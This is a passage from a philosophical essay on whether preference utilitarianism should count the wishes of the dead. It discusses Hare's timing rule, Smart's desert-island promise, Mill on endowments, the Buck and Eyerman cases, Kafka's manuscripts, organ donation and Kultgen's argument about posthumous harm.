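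A better reply is that the case may have little to do with the past. Suppose the stronger preferences belonged to living people on a distant planet, who would never learn whether anyone had satisfied them. It would still seem wrong to end every enjoyment in this world so that some monuments could stand as those people wished. Rønnow-Rasmussen is less sure what to say when a past preference conflicts with a present one that isn't about its holder's experience either. This suggests he is troubled by letting unfelt frustration outweigh felt frustration, which can happen when everyone involved is alive. This worry still counts against Ada's wish, because the neighbours want an experience and nobody will feel the frustration of hers.

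### Giving them less weight

The trustee might compromise by giving Ada a weight of 0.4. Her wish would then score 4, which is enough to keep out 70 neighbours, who score 3.5, but not 100. This seems a reasonable way to treat someone who matters less than she did but still matters. But a weight of 0.6 seems about as reasonable, and it would keep out all 100.

Rønnow-Rasmussen objects to any such discount unless the utilitarian can justify it. In the unrestricted theory, only its strength makes one preference count for more than another. Brandt, who raised the problem of the boy and the roller-coaster, wrote that in some cases it seems plausible not to "ignore past desires altogether", which hints at a discount. Rønnow-Rasmussen notes that Brandt never seems to have explained what he meant by "altogether".

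It might be easier to justify counting some past preferences in full and others not at all. Parfit's conditional desires stop counting once their condition fails, but that leaves all the unconditional ones, including Ada's, and Rønnow-Rasmussen doubts there is an obvious way to divide those. Separating wishes that people abandoned from wishes they kept until they died seems more promising than he suggests, because it gives the expected answer about Tom's sister. But it doesn't help with the empty world, where the dead had abandoned none of their wishes.

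He also considers letting past preferences count only when satisfying them frustrates no living person's preferences. The trustee would then keep the gate locked for Ada's sake until someone wanted to come in. Rønnow-Rasmussen rejects this because he follows the philosopher G. E. Moore, who held that the intrinsic value of a thing depends only on its own nature. If satisfying Ada's wish has intrinsic value when the lane is empty, it must have just as much when a neighbour is standing at the gate. A utilitarian could give up Moore's principle, but the proposal would still be strange, because one neighbour's preference of strength 0.05 would override a wish two hundred times as strong.

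Rønnow-Rasmussen sees only one way out, which is to suppose that satisfying different preferences produces different kinds of value. Satisfying a wish for a closed garden would produce one kind and satisfying a wish to keep a family house another, and we would judge each on its merits. The trustee could then respect Ada's wish while Tom ignored his sister's old one. But $V(x)$ adds up amounts of a single kind of value, so someone who takes this way out can no longer use the sum. Rønnow-Rasmussen accepts that this rules it out for a utilitarian, and concludes that preference utilitarianism has a serious problem.

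### Hare's rule about timing

R. M. Hare, an influential preference utilitarian, excluded wishes like Ada's based on when people have a preference and what time it concerns. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993), in *Logic, Facts and Representation*, explains Hare's terms with cigarettes. A smoker's desire for a cigarette now is a *now-for-now* preference. In an hour he will want another, which will be a *then-for-then* preference. If he now wants to have the willpower to refuse that later cigarette, that is a *now-for-then* preference, because he has it now but it concerns a later time.

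In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare laid down a "requirement of prudence", under which we should give priority to satisfying our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, the ones about the time at which we hold them. So if a smoker's present wish to refuse the next cigarette conflicts with what he will want in an hour, the later preference takes priority. Hare used the requirement to filter other people's preferences too, since his utilitarian agent tries to maximise satisfaction over time for everyone affected.

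When Ada signed her will, her wish about the garden was a now-for-then preference. It concerned a time when she would be dead and have no then-for-then preferences for it to match. Hare's rule therefore gives her wish no weight against the neighbours' preferences, and would have given it none even on the day she signed. One advantage over counting the preferences of whoever is alive at the time of decision is that the trustee gains nothing by waiting for Ada to die. The rule doesn't mention the past, but it gives no weight to posthumous preferences even while the people who have them are alive. If a dying woman begs her brother to look after her garden, what she wants to happen after her death counts for nothing in itself, although her distress and her brother's wishes do count.

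Hare's reasons for the rule were modest, given its consequences. He called it a "simplifying assumption". According to Rønnow-Rasmussen, he adopted it to avoid a complication Brandt had raised about how long preferences last. Brandt asked whether a sadistic wish that lasts for one angry hour should count only 1/720 as much as one that lasts for a month. If duration matters, someone like Ada, who wanted the same thing for decades, could have a very large claim. Hare later said more than once that he could do without the rule.

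The philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that the requirement isn't even prudent, because people sometimes expect their later preferences to rest on a poorer grasp of the facts. A wedding guest may want to go home sober while knowing that after three drinks he will want a fourth, and it would be odd to call it prudent to act on the later wish. Hare could answer that he discards irrational preferences anyway. Persson's objection doesn't directly help Ada, who has no later preferences, but it makes it harder to accept that later preferences should always override now-for-then ones.

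Hare also set aside "external" preferences, which are preferences for anything other than the holder's own experiences. Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is a dying person's wish to be buried in a certain place, which is also now-for-then. In a note, he adds that Hare excluded past preferences that we no longer hold. Hare therefore had three grounds for leaving out Ada's wish, which is external, now-for-then and, since her death, past.

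He did not think, though, that any of this followed from his basic theory, which he admitted seemed to require him to include all preferences. He excluded external preferences for the time being because counting them seemed counter-intuitive, and he saw that excluding them weakened his argument for keeping deathbed promises.

Hare thought that to decide what you ought to do, you should imagine being in each affected person's position, with their preferences. If you do this properly, he claimed, you acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen if you were in that position. You then weigh all these preferences as though they were your own. When the trustee imagines being Ada as she writes her will, he should acquire a wish of strength 10 that the gate would stay locked if he were in her position. Rønnow-Rasmussen sees nothing in this principle that would exempt external preferences.

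Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, disagrees. He thinks the requirement of prudence can easily look ad hoc, but Hare's own method can exclude external preferences without a special rule. On his account, you must imagine both having someone's preference and what it is like for them to have it satisfied or frustrated. If they will never find out which happened, imagining satisfaction is exactly like imagining frustration, so you have no reason to favour either. The trustee would be cheating if he imagined being Ada while using his own knowledge that the neighbours were in her garden.

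Rønnow-Rasmussen replies that felt frustration can be relevant without being the only relevant kind. This repeats the disagreement about Michael and his false friends, and someone who thinks the betrayal was bad for Michael will not be persuaded by Hajdin. Hajdin also suggests that truly external or now-for-then preferences may be rare. Many wishes that sound external could be clumsily expressed wishes about one's own experience. Perhaps some people who ask for a closed garden mainly want the comfort, while they are alive, of believing it will stay closed. Ada's money and instructions suggest that she wanted more than that.

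### Preferences of the living about the dead

The trustee might be able to keep the gate locked without deciding how much weight Ada should have. Suppose that 50 of the 100 neighbours would enjoy a walk but also want him to respect Ada's wish, perhaps because they knew her. If this preference has a strength of 0.12 in each of them, keeping the gate closed scores $50 \times 0.12 = 6$ even with Ada left out, and opening it still scores 5. On balance, these 50 people each prefer a closed garden by 0.07, for a total of 3.5, and the other 50 each prefer an open one by 0.05, for a total of 2.5.

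Hare excludes these neighbours' preference because it is external, meaning that another person's locked gate is not something they experience. His rule about timing doesn't exclude it, since they have the preference now and it is about the present.

If the trustee counts Ada as well, the score for a closed garden rises to 16. Whether this counts her wish twice can matter a good deal, as the results for different numbers of neighbours show:

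| Neighbours | Of whom want Ada's wish respected | Ada counted (closed : open) | Ada left out (closed : open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 10 : 5, closed | 0 : 5, open |
| 300 | 0 | 10 : 15, open | 0 : 15, open |
| 100 | 50 | 16 : 5, closed | 6 : 5, closed |
| 300 | 50 | 16 : 15, closed | 6 : 15, open |

With 300 neighbours, Ada's wish is too weak on its own to keep the gate locked, and so are the combined wishes of the 50 people who side with her, but together they are just strong enough. An equally strong wish of a woman with no friends would not have kept the gate locked.

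The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that a utilitarian should not allow this. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting, because a person benefits from their own preference and again from the preferences of people who want them to succeed. H. L. A. Hart, also a legal philosopher, gave the usual answer, which is that the trustee counts each preference once. Ada had one and each of the 50 has another, and ignoring theirs would treat the 50 as less than equal. Rønnow-Rasmussen thinks that arguments like Dworkin's have not succeeded.

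Hart's arithmetic is right, but whether the trustee should add the preferences together also depends on what the neighbours want. A neighbour who wants the garden closed because of the nesting birds would want that even if Ada had asked for the gate to stay open, so counting her preference alongside Ada's doesn't count the same thing twice. Another neighbour may want only that the trustee give Ada's wish whatever weight it deserves. The trustee already did that when he chose $w$, so adding this neighbour's preference would give Ada's wish more weight than the neighbour wanted. Most of the 50 are probably somewhere in between, and want the wish respected out of affection or loyalty. There is no obvious reason to ignore their preferences, but those preferences depend on Ada having been liked.

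Some of the 50 may want the trustee to obey Ada's will because they hope that someone will obey their own. Fehige and Wessels distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it for the sake of something else, and say that theories of this kind typically count only the first kind of want. Under that rule, a neighbour's hope that her own will is obeyed might count, but her support for Ada's would not count as a further preference.

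The trustee could avoid double counting by leaving Ada out and relying on the living to speak for her, but her wish would then lose its protection as the people who remembered her moved away or died. It could also lose if she had been disliked. Suppose the 50 neighbours wanted the gate opened to spite her, again with a strength of 0.12 each. Opening it would score $5 + 6 = 11$, which would defeat her wish even at full weight. Some preferentialists, as Fehige and Wessels report, would give no weight to malicious preferences, and others would exclude external preferences altogether.

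The effect of excluding external preferences on Ada's wish depends on how "external" is defined. Hare's definition makes her wish external, because a closed garden isn't one of her experiences. The trustee would then have to exclude it along with the neighbours' preferences about it. Fehige and Wessels use a narrower definition, on which a preference is external if its object involves the satisfaction, frustration or existence of other people's preferences. Ada wanted the gate locked whatever anyone else might want, so her wish still counts. The trustee excludes the preferences of neighbours who want her wish respected for her sake, and of those who want it defied out of spite. That leaves the trustee comparing 10 with 5 again, and still having to choose a weight for Ada.

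## Wills, endowments and deathbed promises

The trustee might decide that nothing can be bad for Ada now and that her wish has no weight in itself. He would still have a reason to hesitate before unlocking the gate, because people make wills on the understanding that someone will carry them out. Many philosophers who reject posthumous harm think that reasons like this one justify most of what people do for the dead. One way to test this view is to look for cases where such reasons are missing, and another is to see whether they explain how the law treats the wishes of the dead.

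### The promise on the desert island

In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, J. J. C. Smart (1956) describes a case in which these reasons are almost entirely missing. He imagines being stranded on a desert island with a dying friend and promising to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it won't weaken anyone's faith in promises.

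Breaking the promise would still have a few effects on the living. It would slightly weaken Smart's habit of keeping his word, and he would have to lie whenever anyone asked what his friend had wanted. He still thinks he ought to give the money to the hospital, though he is "pretty sure" that in practice he would keep the promise. If someone found out, perhaps from a note washed ashore in a bottle, he thinks it would be rational for them to condemn him, because condemning people who break promises does good in general, even when breaking a particular promise has done good too.

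Smart defends what he calls extreme utilitarianism, now usually called act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its own consequences. He argues against restricted, or rule, utilitarianism, which judges actions by rules and rules by their consequences. A rule requiring people to keep their promises has good consequences, so a rule utilitarian would normally send the money to the jockey club. But if another accepted rule, such as one about relieving suffering, requires the opposite, even a rule utilitarian looks at the consequences of the particular act.

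Smart thinks it is superstitious to follow a rule that gives the best results 99 per cent of the time when you know that you are in the other 1 per cent. He compares someone who does this to a navigator who trusts a slightly unreliable almanac over his own correct calculation. But he accepts that if you may have miscalculated, or are biased in your own favour, you should probably follow the rule. This matters for wills because the people most tempted to ignore a will often stand to gain by doing so.

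The choice between acts and rules is separate from the choice between pleasure and preferences, so a preference utilitarian can judge either acts or rules. A hedonistic act utilitarian will agree with Smart about the hospital. A preference utilitarian who judges individual acts also has to consider the friend's wish that the jockey club get the money. Suppose his wish has a strength of 10, and the money would satisfy living people's preferences totaling 12 if it went to the hospital and 8 if it went to the club. The hospital wins by 12 to 8 if the friend's wish doesn't count, but the club wins by 18 to 12 if it counts at full weight.

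Most readers probably imagine that the hospital would do far more good than that. If its total were 50, it would still outweigh the alternative by 50 to 18 with the friend counted in full. So a preference utilitarian who gives the dead the same weight as the living will still break many deathbed promises. Anyone who thinks Smart should keep his word even then must believe that a promise does more than add the friend's preference to the total.

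Breaking a promise secretly also does less to protect the practice of promising than it might seem, because people can still know what sort of person made the promise. If the dying friend had read Smart's paper, he would have known that the promise would hold only if nobody found a better use for the money, and he would have died without the reassurance he wanted. Smart comes close to this point when he imagines a society of act utilitarians during a drought. Each might consider secretly watering the flowers, but none does because each knows that the others reason the same way. Smart doesn't apply this reasoning to deathbeds, but in such a society no dying person could get a dependable promise from anyone, and the living would lose something they value.

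An act utilitarian can reply that this is a reason to become someone who reliably keeps promises beforehand, but that it doesn't show that giving the money to the jockey club once the friend is dead has better consequences than giving it to the hospital. That seems correct, but it means that the best kind of person to be, by utilitarian standards, would sometimes act wrongly by those standards. Smart's admission about what he would do in practice suggests that he was this kind of person.

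### What the living gain from honouring wills

Most wills aren't secret, so if the trustee opens Ada's garden, people in the village who are writing their own wills may wonder how safe their instructions are. Partridge relied on this kind of effect and took Alfred Nobel as his example. If Nobel's family had overturned his will and spent the money on hospitals and orphanages instead of prizes, his life would have been no different. But if people commonly overturned wills, nobody could count on one, and a man in Nobel's position might not have made one. Partridge therefore thought of the Nobel Prize as a benefit that later generations receive because people are generally willing to carry out wills.

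People who trust that others will carry out their wills can plan for their families and causes and feel secure about them while they are alive. They may also save more and give more away, though this effect is easy to exaggerate. John Stuart Mill granted that the hope of founding a family estate that would last forever had occasionally made people work harder for a fortune. But he thought the harm such estates did was greater, and that people able to make large fortunes had enough incentive without them. Someone deciding whether to endow a school probably cares a lot about what happens to it in the next fifty years and much less about what happens to it three hundred years from now.

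Survivors' grief is a different reason to honor the wishes of the dead. Ada's sister might be very upset to hear people laughing in the garden, and any utilitarian should count that. But this reason weakens as grief fades, and grief can also be a reason to ignore the wishes. A widower may find it painful to carry out his wife's instruction to sell the house where they raised their children. If grief were the main reason for following wills, he should be free to ignore hers.

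Dees thinks explanations of this kind are too indirect to account for what people feel. Someone who keeps a deathbed promise to her father will usually say she owes it to him, and is unlikely to mention the confidence of strangers drafting wills. Partridge expected this objection and agreed that people think this way, but replied that a conscientious person's thoughts are distinct from what justifies her having that kind of conscience. Society may go better if children simply feel bound by their promises to their parents, just as it may go better if parents love their children without calculating the benefits.

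Dees's second objection is that if the dead really have no interests, we should educate people out of trying to project themselves into the future instead of supporting their illusions. But people who make wills need not expect to gain anything from them after death. Nobel wanted science and peace to advance, and he could want this while believing that he would by then be beyond benefit and harm. Ada could believe the same and still want her garden closed. So it isn't deceptive to carry out wills for the sake of the living.

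### Whether the dead can be wronged without being harmed

Partridge also thought that breaking a promise to the dead or slandering them is wrong, and that we should give them their due. It is less clear whether he thought the dead are the people we wrong. He justified the duty by a social contract, under which people who want their own wishes respected after they die have a reason to support institutions that respect the wishes of the dead. If Nobel's heirs had broken his will, the loss would have fallen on the living, whose own wills would have become less secure. Partridge accepted that we may say a dead man deserves to have a promise kept, but he regarded this as an incomplete way of talking.

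A more literal version would be that the heirs wronged Nobel by breaking an agreement he was party to, which avoids saying that he was worse off. But Heathwood points out that some doubts about posthumous harm also apply to posthumous wrongs. If a person can be harmed only while they exist, their rights may also be open to violation only while they exist. A defender of Partridge could borrow Pitcher's answer and say that the person wronged is the living Nobel. Someone who accepts that answer for wrongs will need a separate reason, such as the experience requirement, to reject it for harms.

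Ott thinks promises to the dead don't bind at all. In an example he takes from another philosopher, Susie promises Jane she will read a poem at Jane's funeral. Ott says Susie may sleep in on the morning of the funeral, though it would be nice of her to go. He compares her promise to one he might make to mow Ahmed's lawn while Ahmed is away for the summer. If Ahmed sells the house in June, the promise lapses because he no longer has an interest in the lawn. Ott thinks Jane's death has the same effect, because she no longer has an interest in anything.

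The comparison isn't convincing. Ahmed wanted the lawn mown because the house was his, and both of them would have understood that the promise depended on this. Jane asked for a reading at her own funeral, so she can't have meant the promise to lapse when she died. If she had known that Susie thought it would, she would have asked somebody else.

Franchitti's account of duties to the dead doesn't require that they be owed to the dead person. She thinks that people in close relationships commit to looking after each other's interests, and that both understand the commitment to extend beyond either one's death. A daughter who brings purple flowers to her mother's grave because her mother loved purple is still acting on a commitment she made while her mother was alive. This account matches what many bereaved people feel more closely than the social contract does. But it explains little about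 the duties of solicitors, judges and trustees who never met the dead person, and they make most of the decisions about large estates.

A utilitarian can't use either account directly, but can count the security of people making wills, the comfort of mourners and the usefulness of reliable promises. If these are the only reasons to honor the wishes of the dead, they should explain roughly how much protection those wishes get and where that protection stops.

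### How long a wish should last

English courts used to protect a donor's wishes very strongly. History Today's *Good for Nothing* reports that Sir John Romilly, a senior English judge, said in 1859 that the Chancery Court would not modernise a charitable trust even if it was of the "most useless description". Ten years later, in *Endowments*, Mill called this attitude a superstition and wrote that it was dying out. He saw no reason why someone who owned a piece of land five hundred years ago should decide its use for as long as the British nation lasted.

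Mill was equally worried about the opposite mistake of banning private gifts for public purposes unless a government body controlled them, as some reformers wanted. He proposed instead that a founder's instructions should stand for a fixed term, perhaps fifty or a hundred years, after which the state could change them as it saw fit. The new purpose would also have to be permanent, so that governments short of money would not be tempted to spend the funds on running costs.

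During the term, the state would have no right to ask whether the money would be more useful elsewhere. It could intervene only to prevent a "clear and positive public mischief", and even then it should stay close to what the founder wanted. Mill's example was a fund that gave money to the poor of a parish, which he thought could demoralise a whole neighbourhood. He suggested that the money could pay for a children's school instead.

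Mill's main reason was that unusual ideas need protection from the majority. Someone had recently left money for a hospital for sick animals, and the newspapers were mocking it. Mill pointed out that Europe had no such institution, that it would be valuable to animals and to medicine, and that a person willing to pay for one was born perhaps once in several centuries. If gifts were valid only when most people approved of them, nobody would try such experiments. A term of fifty or a hundred years would give a good idea time to become widely accepted.

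The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments*, published the same month, accepted the principle but argued that thirty to forty years would be plenty, since many schemes are silly from the start and a single generation is long enough to find out which. The two sides disagreed about how long it takes to test an idea, and neither suggested that the founder's claim faded at a particular rate.

A fixed term fits indirect reasons much better than it fits the idea that a dead person's preference has some weight $w$. Under Mill's plan, the state can't override a founder's wishes in the forty-ninth year, even for a much better use of the money, but it can ignore them in the fifty-first. It would be strange if the value of satisfying his preference collapsed between those two dates. Patents also expire on a fixed day, which makes sense because their purpose is to encourage invention and a limited period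 is enough for that. But Mill's reasons were not all indirect. He also wrote that overriding a gift too early is an offence against the giver's liberty and property, and he saw no reason why respect for people's free choices should stop when they die.

*The Invisible Hand from the Grave* (Lam, 2019) describes the fee tail, familiar from Jane Austen's novels, which let a landowner fix who would inherit an estate generation after generation. Each heir could use the land but couldn't sell it freely or choose a different successor. In the late seventeenth century, English judges began to develop the Rule against Perpetuities, which eventually limited such control to "lives in being" plus 21 years. This meant roughly the lifetime of the youngest affected person who was already alive, plus another 21 years, or about a century in practice. Wellington Burt, an American railway owner, used nearly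 all of that time out of spite, making his descendants wait 91 years for his money.

In England the limit for most new private trusts is now a flat 125 years. Many American states have instead loosened or abolished their limits. Delaware abolished its limit for everything except land in 1995, and Alaska followed in 1997. Lam explains that the states wanted to attract rich customers to their banks and trust companies. The result was the dynasty trust, which can pay a family's descendants for ever on conditions set by its founder, such as that they enter a certain profession or don't convert to Catholicism. The states gave the wishes of the dead more protection because it suited some of the living (though not the descendants bound by the conditions), not because they had discovered that the dead have stronger claims than anyone had thought.

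Lam compares these arrangements with letting the dead vote and concludes that posthumous rights have no justification. He thinks that the interests of the living completely explain whatever we seem to owe the dead, and that there is overriding reason to follow the wishes of the living when they differ from those of the dead. He also argues that the law is inconsistent. In a shorter essay, *Is it Moral to Respect the Wishes of the Dead*, he notes that a widow who promised her dying husband not to remarry is legally free to break her word, and that companies don't have to follow a dead founder's views on where to build factories. Yet courts will enforce a condition attached to a gift of money even when nobody alive wants it enforced.

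This inconsistency may have a reasonable explanation. Being unable to remarry would be a terrible burden, while a grandson who dislikes the condition on a legacy can turn the money down. Lam answers that it may be cruel to make someone choose between a million dollars and the person they love. That is a good argument against some conditions, but a weaker one against carrying out wills in general, because living people who are writing wills want them to be carried out.

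An English court would probably not uphold Ada's instruction. A charity can last for ever, but keeping the public out of a garden is not a charitable purpose, and courts rarely enforce a private trust that has a purpose but no beneficiaries. In *Brown v. Burdett* (1882), the court refused to enforce a will's instruction to block up most of a house for twenty years. The trustee's question about the gate may therefore be purely moral.

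### A charity with too much money

When a charitable purpose fails, a court can redirect the money to a similar one. This power is called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". The hard cases arise when the purpose is still possible but the money would do far more good elsewhere.

The best-known example began in 1975, when Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died and left most of her estate to help the needy of Marin and for other charitable purposes there. The bequest was mostly shares in an oil company and was worth around $10 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and the bequest's value rose to more than $250 million. Marin was already one of the richest counties in the United States. In 1984 the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of the income in poorer counties nearby. It argued that Buck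 could not have foreseen the windfall and would have wanted to share it.

In 1986 the court refused to let the foundation spend the money outside Marin. Marin still had needy people and plenty of charitable projects, so the purpose was neither impossible nor impracticable, and the judge held that cy-près was not available merely because the money could do more good elsewhere. The foundation gave up its role, and a new one in Marin took over.

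The court gave Buck's wish more protection than it would have had if the judge had counted her preference as though she were alive. Adding up preferences at $w = 1$ would have set her one strong preference against those of many thousands of poor people in San Francisco and Oakland, and she would almost certainly have lost. The court did not add up preferences, and it treated where the money would do most good as irrelevant. The judge's approach resembles that of Smart's rule utilitarian more than that of a preference utilitarian who counts the dead.

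Rule utilitarians defend enforcing a donor's terms on the grounds that donors need to know no one will redirect their gifts whenever a better cause appears, since one nearly always exists. This is persuasive for ordinary gifts but less so for Buck's. She was giving away about $10 million, and few people in her position would have kept their money because a court might share out an unexpected gain of twenty-five times that amount. A rule allowing exceptions for enormous windfalls would probably have protected donors nearly as well and helped many more people, though it would be hard to stop courts from widening the exception.

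The law has since given courts a little more freedom to change the purpose of a charitable gift. The Uniform Trust Code, a model law that many American states have adopted, lets courts apply cy-près when a charitable purpose has become wasteful. English law allows it when the original purpose is no longer a suitable and effective use of the money, and requires courts to consider the spirit of the gift. Even so, a court doesn't just choose the best available charity. Staying close to the donor's purpose may reassure future donors, but it also fits the view that the donor's wish matters in itself.

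### An order to destroy a house

Louise Johnston, who died in 1973, owned a house at 4 Kingsbury Place in St Louis. In her will, she told her executor to knock it down, sell the land and add the proceeds to her estate. She gave no reason. Neighbours sued to stop the demolition, and in *Eyerman v. Mercantile Trust* (1975) a Missouri appeals court ruled in their favour.

The house was worth about $40,000. After paying for the demolition and selling the empty plot, the executor would have had about $650 left, so Johnston's heirs would have lost more than $39,000. The neighbours' houses would also have lost value. The majority held that such pointless destruction was against public policy. A living owner can usually demolish her own house, but the majority reasoned that having to bear the loss herself restrains her whims, whereas Johnston had put the whole loss on other people.

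On this reasoning, we have less evidence of how strongly a person wants something when they don't have to pay for it. It doesn't follow that Johnston's wish counted for nothing because she was dead. The reasoning should help a preference utilitarian, who needs to know how strong her preference was. If someone gives up $39,000 to see her house demolished, she must want it badly, but writing a sentence in a will costs nothing. The dissenting judge complained that the majority had assumed Johnston was acting on a whim. Johnston may have had a good reason and kept it to herself, as most people do with private matters.

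Protecting people who make wills would, if anything, have favoured the demolition. The court instead put first the losses of the heirs and neighbours, who are also living. So one can describe both this decision and the one in Marin as protecting the living, although one overrode a will and the other upheld it. The indirect explanation is therefore weaker than it first appears. Unless someone can say in advance how much security future testators need and what it is worth, an appeal to the interests of the living can justify almost any result.

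Ada's case is milder than Johnston's. Her instruction keeps people from enjoying the garden, but it doesn't destroy anything, and a later trustee can always open the gate. Overriding a wish is less urgent when the mistake can be corrected.

### Kafka's manuscripts

Franz Kafka died in 1924, leaving two notes in which he asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished papers unread. Brod published them instead, including *The Trial* in 1925 and *The Castle* in 1926. Kafka's reputation depends heavily on both novels.

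Brod had made no promise. He said that when Kafka told him a few years earlier of his plan to have his papers burned, he answered that he would not do it. Brod argued that Kafka would have chosen another executor if he had been completely determined. This is a reasonable argument about what Kafka wanted, but not a decisive one, because Kafka may have trusted nobody else or may have hoped that Brod would give in.

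Suppose that Kafka really wanted everything burned. A hedonistic utilitarian would still publish, given how much readers have enjoyed the novels. A preference utilitarian would find publishing harder to justify. In 1924 nobody wanted to read *The Trial*, because hardly anyone knew it existed. If Brod had burned it, he would have satisfied Kafka's strong preference and disappointed no readers. To justify publishing, a preference utilitarian has to count preferences that readers acquired only because Brod published, or appeal to a general wish for good books that the novel would help to satisfy. The first option is controversial because it seems to imply that creating new wants just to satisfy them is valuable. The second is safer, but it is hard to say how much one more great novel would do to satisfy that general wish.

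Indirect reasons don't clearly favour either side. If writers expect their executors to disobey them, some will burn their drafts themselves, and we may lose books that the writers would have come to value. But executors who disobey will also save books like *The Trial*. Many people who are glad that Brod published it also feel that he did something to Kafka that needs an excuse. That feeling is hard to explain if only the effect on other writers mattered, since that effect was probably small in this case.

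### Organ donation

Ignoring the wishes of the dead could do the most good in organ donation, because surgeons can save several lives with one person's organs. In England, the law doesn't require the family's agreement if an adult has recorded a decision to donate, but hospital staff rarely go ahead when the family objects. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, reported in 2016 that 547 families had refused since 2010 although they knew their relative was on the donor register. It estimated that about 1,200 people had missed a possible transplant as a result. Since 2020, English law has presumed that most adults are willing to donate, but hospitals still consult families, who can still refuse. Most American states forbid relatives to overrule a recorded decision to donate.

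Counting only the interests of the living can't explain the English practice. The donor's wish and the patients' interests both support donation, and the patients have far more at stake than the family. If the practice is defensible, it must be because of some further effect. Hospitals may fear that a public quarrel with a grieving family would make others leave the register, and doctors rely on relatives for the donor's medical history. Whether these effects justify losing so many transplants is an empirical question. The main reason for the practice may be that staff find it too painful to override a family in the next room.

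Dees describes the opposite case, in which Antonio has always told his family that he wants to be buried intact. When he dies, his wife Claire authorises the doctors to take his organs, reasoning that he no longer has any interests and that the organs could save lives. In Britain and the United States, a valid refusal by Antonio would stop her. The law therefore lets one dead person's wish outweigh the lives of several patients, which it could hardly do if it gave his preference the same weight as each of theirs.

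Dees accepts that indirect reasons might justify respecting Antonio's refusal, since organ donation is an established system that people need to trust. But he notes that people who decline to become donors often worry that doctors won't try as hard to save them, which is a fear about what happens before death.

He therefore adds a case in which nobody has expectations to protect. Tyrone dies in a car accident at 27. He was never keen on having children, but his mother Carla longs for a grandchild. She asks the doctors to retrieve his sperm so that she can pay a surrogate. Hardly anyone thinks about this possibility when planning for their own death, so agreeing to Carla's request would upset few people's plans.

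Suppose that the child will have a happy life and that nobody will ever find out how it was conceived. This sets aside objections on the child's behalf and the worry that the case would make other people anxious. A hedonist then has no objection left. A preference utilitarian who gives Tyrone's preferences full weight probably has none either, because his reluctance was mild and Carla's wish is very strong. Anyone who still thinks the doctors should refuse must believe that whether to have children was Tyrone's decision, no matter how much stronger his mother's wish is.

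## Adding up the preferences of past generations

Counting the wishes of the dead is easiest when there is one dead person with one wish. Ada's wish has a strength of 10, and the trustee compares it with what the neighbours want. But Ada asked for the garden to stay closed for ever, so there is no limit to how many times someone might go against her wish. Many other people have also died and left wishes. If frustrations add up, either fact could make the dead count for far more than most people would expect.

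### Rosa and the cult

Kultgen uses the first fact to argue that nothing can harm the dead. He imagines a woman called Rosa who achieves everything she sets out to do and dies contented at a hundred. Her only desire about what happens after her death is a weak one, that people say only good things about her whenever they mention her. Almost everyone forgets her, except for some neighbours who think she was the Antichrist. They start a cult whose members ritually speak ill of her every day, and it lasts for thousands of years.

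If each insult harms Rosa a little, the harms eventually outweigh everything good in her life. Suppose her life was worth a million units, each insult subtracts a tenth of a unit, and thirty members insult her once a day. She loses three units a day, so her total falls below zero after a little over nine hundred years. Smaller insults or a better life would only delay this. Kultgen calls this result Posthumous Repugnancy, after Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives.

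The story assumes the time-of-object view, on which the insults harm Rosa when the cult utters them. On the time-of-desire view, her life stops being worth living as soon as she forms the desire, although she feels wonderful and has no idea that anything is wrong. Kultgen accepts that her well-being while alive is then not high, but he finds it just as repugnant that one weak desire could ruin a life. That view would also have the odd implication that, if abandoned desires don't count, the kindest thing anyone could do for Rosa would be to persuade her, before she died, to stop caring what people said about her.

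Kultgen illustrates how hard the result is to believe with the example of Will, who has had a wonderful life and has a couple of hours left. If someone told Will that small posthumous harms sometimes make a life like his not worth living, it would be unreasonable for him to start fearing that this was true of his own. Kultgen also imagines telling Rosa about the cult on her thirtieth birthday. If she killed herself that day, she would prevent the insults but lose seventy excellent years. A person facing decades of torture might reasonably consider suicide, but Rosa clearly shouldn't, even though the theory implies that she too is heading for a life not worth living.

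Some philosophers accept Parfit's conclusion, so a defender of posthumous harm might also accept the conclusion about Rosa. Kultgen replies that people accept Parfit's conclusion because avoiding it means denying something that seems obvious, such as the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. To avoid the conclusion about Rosa, we only have to deny that events after death can harm us, and many people already doubt that they can.

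### Whether the insults add up

Rosa had only one desire about her reputation, so perhaps the first insult frustrated it and the rest made no difference. Kultgen answers with two men whose desire for a faithful partner is equally strong and lasts five years. One man's partner kisses somebody else once, while Dwight's partner has a long affair and is unfaithful fifty times. Neither man finds out or feels any effects. If unfelt events can harm people at all, Dwight is surely worse off. A critic might say that the affair frustrates Dwight's single desire to a greater degree, or that he has many similar desires and each infidelity frustrates a different one. But then the cult could also frustrate Rosa's single desire more and more, or frustrate many similar desires of hers.

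The idea that a desire can be frustrated by degrees may help the critic more than Kultgen allows, because degrees can have a maximum. Perhaps Rosa's desire is as frustrated as it can be once everyone who mentions her speaks ill of her. The cult would reach that point on its first day, and since the desire was weak, even its complete frustration would harm her only a little. The drawback is that a woman with the same desire who was insulted once and never mentioned again would be just as badly off as Rosa.

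One could also hold that no number of posthumous harms can outweigh the good in a life. Parfit similarly preferred a century of ecstasy to an endless life in which the only good things were muzak and potatoes, and thought that no amount of muzak and potatoes could be as good for him. Kultgen objects that a ranking like this makes posthumous harm trivial. The slightest dip in a living person's euphoria would be worse than an infinite series of the worst posthumous harms, so an executor could ignore a will just to avoid signing some forms. This is a good objection to ranking every harm in life above every harm after death. It doesn't apply to the more modest view that posthumous insults can outweigh a headache but not a hundred good years, though someone who holds that view has to say which goods in life the insults can outweigh.

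An example from Kultgen suggests that later insults do no less harm than earlier ones. A travelling salesman moves to a new region every three months for thirty years. Someone with a grudge from their schooldays follows him and slanders him in each new place, and he never notices. If the first slander is bad for him, the last one, about 120 moves later, seems no less bad, since the only difference is how many came before it. Kultgen sees no reason why harms after death should be different.

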